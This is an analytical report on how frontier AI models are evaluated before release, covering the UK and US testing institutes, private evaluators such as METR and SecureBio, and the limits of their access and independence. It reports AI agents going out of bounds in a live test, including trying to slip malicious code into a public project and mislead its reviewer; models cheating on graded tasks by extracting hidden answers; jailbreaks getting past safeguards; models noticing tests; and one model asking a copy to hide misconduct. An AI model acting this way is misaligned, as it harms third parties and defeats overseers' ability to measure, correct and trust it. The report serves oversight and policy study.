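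Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to mislead the reviewer, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates can't be generalized to other settings. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. The models also ran without filters that ordinary users cannot remove.

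The institute accepted part of the blame. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as the models improved, and it had not set up live monitoring of the test. Errors in some task instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. These errors explain only some of the behaviour, since agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute says it is now tightening its network controls, adding live monitoring, and checking that tasks can be solved as intended.

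General security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then contained the incident within about an hour. The Institute describes the behaviour as precisely what it exists to uncover, which is a little generous because the test was not designed to detect it.

An evaluator that investigates its own mistake has the same conflict of interest as a developer that tests its own model. The institute said it intended to have METR do an independent review, though the two had not yet agreed on its scope. The review would be a modest version of the back-checks in Gujarat.

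### Access lost and regained

In the summer and autumn of 2026, it became obvious that the institute depended on the American government's consent as much as the developers'.

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce banned non-US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By late July the UK AI Security Institute was running Mythos 5 in the tests that went wrong.

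Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute was not among them. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

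Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

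It is unclear how strictly anyone applied this policy before September. The institute tested Astra before release, but American testers may have gone first. If so, the policy could mean a delay rather than a refusal. Even a delay does damage if the result comes too late for the decision to release.

On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic ever supplied Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described the tests as having resumed, though ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about access to the current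 generation but warned that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The institute is only partly independent. It does well on two of the four parts of independence, since developers don't pay it and it writes its own conclusions. But developers control whether it tests a model at all, and the scope of its tests depends on which versions they supply and which filters they let it switch off. After the White House request, a developer that wants the institute to test its model may now also have to wait for a third party's permission, a problem the definition of independence doesn't cover.

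The British government, which funds the institute, also has its own interests. It wants to attract AI companies as well as check them, and in September Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters that he was looking for a "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and keeping it safe. An institute that depends on goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies or its own ministers, but the published cyber work shows little sign of this. The institute reported that Mythos Preview could take over a network by itself, and it later named both companies' models in an incident that also embarrassed the institute.

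It is harder to tell whether the findings change what developers do. OpenAI has credited British and American government testers with specific improvements to its systems, but the institute could not have required any of them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the institute a version that refused fewer requests, asked it to test safeguards as well as capabilities, and published its cyber results in the system card. An internal OpenAI group then judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

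### What the institute publishes

The institute's cyber posts are unusually useful to outsiders. They give the number of attempts, the token limit, the scores of earlier models and the ways a result could mislead, which is enough to work out the confidence intervals above. The incident report and a longer technical report came out within about a month of the discovery.

The timing of publication is less satisfactory. In February 2026 the institute estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from the 8 months it estimated the previous November. It presented the February figure in its May post, by which time Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend. There may be good reasons to brief officials first, but companies planning their defences could have used the figure earlier.

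The AI Security Institute warns that later versions of the same model can change its estimates considerably, even without a new release. The newer Mythos checkpoint is an example, since a reader who saw only the first post would have believed for weeks that no model could solve "Cooling Tower".

Other information stays private or comes out by accident. The institute does not publish a running list of the models it has asked for, received and been refused, so the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the press and from a letter to MPs. In its posts on Mythos Preview, cyber trends and the July incident, the institute does not state whether a developer asked for redactions. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which briefed Burnham on the growing risks, came out in November after he asked the institute to publish it, according to 10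 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Disclosure is therefore close to "met" for the cyber tests the institute writes up, and "partly met" for its work as a whole. Publishing a simple log of requests and refusals would provide much of the missing disclosure without revealing anything about how to misuse a model.

### The missing law

The Commons committee wants Parliament to pass an AI Safety and Security Bill in its next session. Its list of ten gaps includes the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment. It recommends a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or ban a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the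 institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

This separation may make developers franker with the institute than they would be with a body that can block their product. De Zoete attributes the institute's access to "trusted relationships". If the institute became the regulator, it might gain the right to demand models but lose some of the cooperation that makes its tests informative. However, even if it stays separate, developers would surely expect its findings to reach the regulator, so they might become more guarded.

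The commentator oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute's job is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government about them, not to act on them. The commentator is replying to some people who argue that the institute already makes a law on frontier models unnecessary.

The government's plans fall far short of what the committee wants. Ministers announced them on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They include possible changes to a cyber security bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (quoted in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).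 She added that even the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services that suffer an attack. On 30 November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

A British law would also have limited reach. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and Britain's strongest leverage over them is probably access to its market. A rule requiring tests before sale could work for models that companies want to sell in Britain, but it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering outside the United States.

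## The US government's testing centre

The United States set up its own testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce.

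Like the British institute, the centre can test an unreleased American model only if the developer hands it over. It also tests Chinese models that anyone can download, for which it needs no permission.

### Agreements with the developers

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the agreements as not legally binding.

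The centre's two older agreements with developers survived the change of government in January 2025. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated the older two to fit the Trump administration's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not list the changed terms. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

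The centre's February 2025 agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests of AI models for governments and businesses, covers joint research rather than access to models. Its first product, DualChem, came out in October 2026. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognized that someone could misuse the answer.

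Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in training. This has a little of the intended benefit of unannounced access, because a developer that knows the test date still can't prepare its model for particular questions. But an accuracy score doesn't determine whether a model should be held back. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, leaves that decision to the government.

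### No duty to submit a model

Testing was still voluntary in October 2026. In its May announcement, NIST wrote that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", so developers choose whether to hand over a model and whether to act on the findings.

On 3 August the White House said it had finalized a framework for testing advanced American models. The framework is also voluntary and covers hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework may contain pass marks, but outsiders can't check whether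 a model has met them without knowing what they are.

In late September, an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which explains the centre's latest name. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that President Trump soon afterwards created a task force and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. Its advice is due around the start of February 2027, so any duty to submit models by December 2026 would have to come before that deadline.

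Developers may feel pressure to take part in the centre's voluntary testing. In June its parent, the Department of Commerce, banned foreign use of two Anthropic models, which gives developers a good reason to cooperate with the department's testers. But this pressure is a poor substitute for a known sanction, because a developer can't tell in advance which result would bring a ban.

Government purchasing could give bad test results a more predictable consequence. According to NIST, the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations of AI at the purchasing stage. A developer could then lose a sale because of a bad result, without any new law.

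### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The best public evidence on how the centre tests American models is from late 2024, when it and the British institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The Claude test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The o1 test left out safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits experts from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies with helping the centre.

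Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several older ones. In the hacking tests, a model got ten attempts at each challenge and passed if it succeeded at least once.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level solved | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
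| US: improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of the gaps in hacking scores are tiny when counted in tasks. Claude solved 13 of the 40 American challenges, and the best older model solved 14. On the 14 apprentice tasks in the Claude test, Claude led by five to four. o1 did better on the American challenges, solving 18. It solved every challenge that any older model had solved, so it differed from the best of them on only four. If two models were equally good and four challenges were solved by only one of them, the same model would have solved all four about one time in eight.

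The figures also seem to depend on how the testers set up the test. Claude scored 57% at improving machine-learning models in the first round. In the second round it was one of the older models used for comparison, but the best score among those models on the same test was 49%. Either the American institute left Claude out of that comparison, or a change in the setup lowered its score by at least eight points, almost as much as its original lead. The o1 results are also inconsistent. The two institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives o1 a score of 46% on the apprentice tasks, while NIST's summary of the same test gives 36%.

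The result on safeguards is much clearer. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked on Claude. The British testers added their own attacks and also routinely got past the safeguards. NIST notes that other developers' models had the same weakness.

Anthropic received the findings before it released the model, but no result could have counted as a failure. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tell readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model is safe or fit for release. They had only a "limited period of access", whose length they don't give, and they expected ordinary users to find better ways to use the model and get around its safeguards. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what the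 model could do.

For the o1 test, OpenAI supplied an early version of the model that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. This version also had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to add workarounds. The British institute did not publish its biology results for either model.

NIST published the Claude results on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after o1's. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its system card for o1 but left out the results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions the joint testing. Early users of either model could therefore learn that two governments had tested it, but could not yet read the governments' reports.

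### Few reports on American models since

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Very little of this work is public. As of 4 June 2026, NIST's list of news about the centre included an item on its work with American developers but no full report on an American model after o1.

Secrecy makes sense for an unreleased model, since a report could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Both reasons get weaker after release. The British institute's detailed posts on its hacking tests suggest that the American centre could publish something similar. For American models since 2024, the disclosure criterion is close to "not met".

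The centre has been much more open about Chinese models. It published evaluations of several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In July 2026 it published assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

American models appear in this work mainly for comparison, and they are not always named. The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was another joint project with the British institute. It gives the American results only as figures for a group of models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so readers cannot tell how any particular American model performed.

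### Testing without permission

These Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers have published the weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can download a copy of the model and run it.

Once the centre has its own copy of the model's weights, it no longer depends on the developer. It can start on any day, try a task as often as it likes and retrain its copy to remove refusals. The developer can't see the test, block it or quietly replace the model halfway through. A second team can also download the same weights and repeat the work, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

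The weights of a closed model, such as Claude, stay on the developer's computers. After the release, a tester can buy access as an ordinary customer, but the developer's filters stay on, and the developer may notice the testing and close the account.

In its largest published comparison, the centre ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

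- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.
- In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

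The results on jailbreaks and planted instructions are useful to any business thinking of building on DeepSeek's models, and the centre didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to get them.

The centre can also work quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre's 21-page assessment is dated 8 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and notes that Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The institutes probably tested the model through an online service, so they may not have had the full freedom that a downloaded copy gives.

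Open weights come close to unannounced access, but only for the finished product. By the time the centre can download a model, so can everyone else, and the developer can't call back the copies. A test at that point can warn users and help defenders prepare, but can't stop the release. (For a closed model, a developer could at least still add filters or withdraw it.)

The centre also can't learn from a downloaded model's weights whether DeepSeek tested for dangerous abilities, who approved the release, or what stronger models the company already uses internally. To find out, it would need the company's cooperation, which a Chinese developer is unlikely to offer the American government. On the five-condition scale, unannounced access is therefore "partly met" for open-weight models. It is "not met" for unreleased American models, as in any standard pre-deployment test.

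### A new government and a new mission

The institute grew out of an executive order by President Biden, and President Trump revoked Biden's orders on AI within a week of taking office. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name and mission. He said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The complaint was odd because the institute tested models by voluntary agreement.

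Much of the technical work carried over, including tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. The centre now has agreements with five developers instead of two. Its new tasks include assessing foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and tracking international competition. In its AI Action Plan, the administration directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, which probably explains much of the imbalance in the centre's reports.

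In 2024 the institutes warned that their tests could not reliably compare different models' capabilities. But a year later Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre had also compared the models' prices and counted how often they repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. Both may matter to a buyer, but they have more to do with national rivalry than with whether a model is safe to release.

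That doesn't mean the centre distorts its results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A centre that wanted to flatter American companies would be unlikely to volunteer this finding. The bias is more likely to be in which findings the government publishes than in the findings themselves.

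The definition of independence does not cover a change of mission or the White House request that affected the British institute. Lutnick could give the centre a new mission by announcement, and so could his successor. Congress could make that harder by writing into law the centre's tasks and a duty to publish results on both American and foreign models.

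## Short reviews by private evaluators before release

Private evaluators have tested unreleased models since early 2023, when OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team tried to find out whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reports that the model was ineffective at all three in preliminary tests. But the testers never had the final version, and they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on their tasks), which might have brought out more ability.

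METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, test unreleased models that developers give them access to for days or weeks. METR was previously ARC Evals, which announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

### What evaluators receive

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models that METR had published by September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The report on GPT-4o came out almost three months after the model's launch. Those on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol came out on launch day, so early users could read them.

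Evaluators now get more kinds of access than in 2023, though not necessarily more time:

| Date | Model | Evaluator | What OpenAI supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | GPT-4 | METR (then ARC Evals) | Early versions, without fine-tuning |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | The model, its written reasoning, and answers to a checklist on whether the results might mislead |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, with content filters off |
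| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR and SecureBio | A launch version and one without safeguards; METR also saw the raw reasoning and got answers to a questionnaire on risk |
| Before September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Four business days of access |

The GPT-5 entry comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2025), and NPR took the Astra figure from a disclosure by SecureBio.

For the April test OpenAI switched off its filters, but GPT-5.5 still refused many requests because of its training. It refused protein-design tasks so often that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions about its ability. The GPT-5.6 Sol variant that OpenAI supplied in June avoided this problem because it had no trained refusals.

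SecureBio still learned a fair amount in April. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on 322 questions about practical virology, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints. In the automated tasks, the model sometimes wrote that it could not help but then did part or all of the work, which a simple count of refusals would have missed. SecureBio reported that it did not systematically test whether jailbreaks would defeat the safeguards.

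The April window contained six weekdays. For Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received only four. Two tests are too few to establish a trend, but the more capable model was not given a longer testing period.

Evaluators' right to publish has also remained limited. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. The same terms applied to GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a tiered system that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. Under that system, evaluators doing narrow reviews, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, but those in the two higher tiers don't.

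In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review. However, OpenAI had a contractual right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Independence is "partly met" in practice, but only because OpenAI chose not to use that right.

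### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

To turn the results into a time horizon, METR fits a curve that looks roughly like this:

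chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

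An evaluator can score such an attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, passes three by cheating, and fails four. If b is 1, the formula reduces to h = 16 × successes ÷ failures, which gives the figures in the second column below. The third and fourth columns show METR's results for Sol.

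| Treatment of cheating | Invented example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 3 successes, 7 failures: about 7 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 successes, 4 failures: 12 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 6 successes, 4 failures: 24 hours | Over 270 hours | None given |

The invented estimates differ by a factor of three and a half, and METR's by a factor of at least 24. METR's largest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, but the tasks take people a day at most, so reaching that figure meant extending the curve far beyond the data. Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

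METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under review.

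### Why the time horizon is a poor pass mark

A rule might forbid the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. An evaluator who counts cheating as failure would get 11.3 hours from the record of Sol's attempts and pass the model, while one who excludes attempts that involved cheating would get 71 hours from the same record and fail it. Both methods are defensible, so the rule does not set a measurable target.

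The obvious fix is to write the scoring method into the rule, but either choice has a bad side effect. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats a lot looks less capable, so its developer would find it easier to pass. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it never did. (On the other hand, breaking into a test environment is a skill that evaluators should worry about in its own right.)

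Someone also has to decide which attempts were cheating. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so two teams using the same scoring rule could still get different results. Even under METR's usual rule, a pass mark of 20 hours would fall well inside the interval of 5 to 40 hours.

Sol isn't the only model with such an uncertain estimate. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. METR was still warning about the problem in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

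Even the ranking of models can depend on the scoring. Transformer points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6.

A more workable rule might void any test in which cheating exceeds a set rate and require another test before release. Evaluators would still need to agree on a definition of cheating, but a developer would no longer gain from a model that cheats. Without such a rule, the time horizon can help track progress and inform judgements about risk, but it can't determine whether a model may be released.

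### When the model notices the test

A model may recognize a test from an artificial task or signs of grading software. This evaluation awareness gives it a warning, much as an announced inspection warns a company. The model might then behave better than in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task to seem harmless.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came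 from the models noticing the tests.

Evaluators and developers have continued to find the problem in 2026, though the main reports on Sol and Astra show that it exists more clearly than they show its extent. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not give a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam said he thinks developers are losing the ability to see how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

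A rate would probably be too low anyway, because evaluators can only count awareness that shows up in what the model writes. Their best evidence is still the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In 2025, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This method depends on models continuing to reason openly, and a developer that penalizes suspicious reasoning may teach the model to conceal it. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training Sol against its chain of thought.

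OpenAI told METR about incidents during Sol's internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company whose monitoring catches such incidents would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

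An evaluator can't conclude much from the rate of misbehaviour alone. A high rate may show that monitoring works, and a low rate may show that the model is well behaved or that it hides its misbehaviour well. METR says an evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems to tell these apart, which a traditional pre-deployment test does not provide.

That is one reason METR's *Progress Report* (2026) favours regular assessments of a whole company over tests of a single model at its release. METR has since placed researchers inside Anthropic. Observing models for longer should help with those that behave differently during a formal test, because evaluators can compare the test with records of ordinary work. The comparison won't help if a model always acts as though it is being watched, but in that case the monitoring itself may prevent misbehaviour.

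### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It accepts no funding from AI companies, no donations from employees of frontier developers and no payment for its evaluations. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

One of METR's donors is the UK's AI Security Institute, which intends to have METR review the July 2026 tests in which AI agents attacked real targets online. This is awkward because METR would be checking the conduct of one of its funders, much as Gujarat's auditors checked the plants that paid them, though on a far smaller scale and with a public list of donors.

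METR received about $17 million from a collective of donors in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In 2026 it secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, Business Standard reports. At the time of an earlier interview with its chief executive, Beth Barnes, METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. If all 35 were paid that maximum, $71 million would cover their salaries for about four years. Barnes said the shortage was of talent rather than money.

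SecureBio's AI team also grew, tripling in size in 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe (2026) in *SecureBio AI*. But few people can do this work, and many of them know each other. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so they will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

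Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not all of them. METR uses large amounts of free computing on developers' models, and it has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is meant to balance the skills it needs against possible bias.

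If OpenAI stopped inviting an evaluator in METR's position to test its models, the evaluator would lose access to the models that make its work worth funding, though it would not go bankrupt.

### The AEF-1 minimum conditions

Several evaluators have tried to improve their position by agreeing on the terms they need. They did so through an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, which produced AEF-1. SecureBio helped to write the standard, and SecureBio applies its main requirements as follows:

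- The evaluator asks for a version close to the one that users will get, and for another without safeguards. Its report lists the versions it received and says if access was inadequate.
- It discloses who funded the work and any other conflict of interest.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public report.
- It describes the tests, the settings, the results and the period of access in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
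- It withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property.

SecureBio keeps some test questions that no outside body ever sees, and checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it shares. A large gap would suggest that a model had learned the shared questions in training. SecureBio also reports only overall scores, so that a developer can't train a model to do better on particular tasks. Scale AI's private chemistry questions offer similar protection.

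AEF-1 binds the evaluators who adopt it but doesn't require developers to meet its conditions. For Astra, SecureBio got four business days, while the standard treats 20 as a usual minimum. SecureBio could disclose the shortfall, which is useful to readers, but it could not make OpenAI provide more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

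Evaluators could refuse any test that falls short of the standard. A single refusal would probably achieve little, because the developer could find someone less demanding or release the model without an outside test. A joint refusal would achieve more, particularly if customers or governments expected to see an outside report. But evaluators who believe a model may be dangerous will be reluctant to give up even four days of testing it.

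The standard also does little to stop a company from vetoing publication. SecureBio's limits on redactions don't help if the company can withhold the whole report.

### Why developers limit time and access

Developers have some good reasons to limit outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside tests complement internal ones but can't replace them, since a company's own staff know its systems best. Repeating every test takes time and computing power, and rechecking a few important results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. The Forum also points out that few organisations can do this work securely, and that it has no technical standards, so evaluators' results are hard to compare.

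The shortage of evaluators is probably the strongest of these arguments against a long minimum period. An organisation of METR's size could not spend 20 business days on every model from every large developer without neglecting its other work. Evaluators could run longer tests only if there were more of them or if they tested fewer models.

Security is also a serious concern. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer that had lent METR an unreleased model without safeguards could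 reasonably have been alarmed.

These arguments support limits on what evaluators may take away and where they may work, but they are less convincing as reasons to limit a test to four or five days. The Forum itself says that the depth of an assessment should depend partly on the risk, and that reviews of a company's reasoning work best with enough time for analysis and for discussion with the developer. A company that fears leaks can have evaluators work on its own premises and equipment for four weeks as easily as for four days. The extra weeks would mainly delay the release.

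## GPT-6 Astra and the decision to release

A longer test is worth a delay only if its result can change what the developer does. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and saw the model attack targets outside its task, but the institute had no power over what OpenAI did next.

### Four weeks from warning to release

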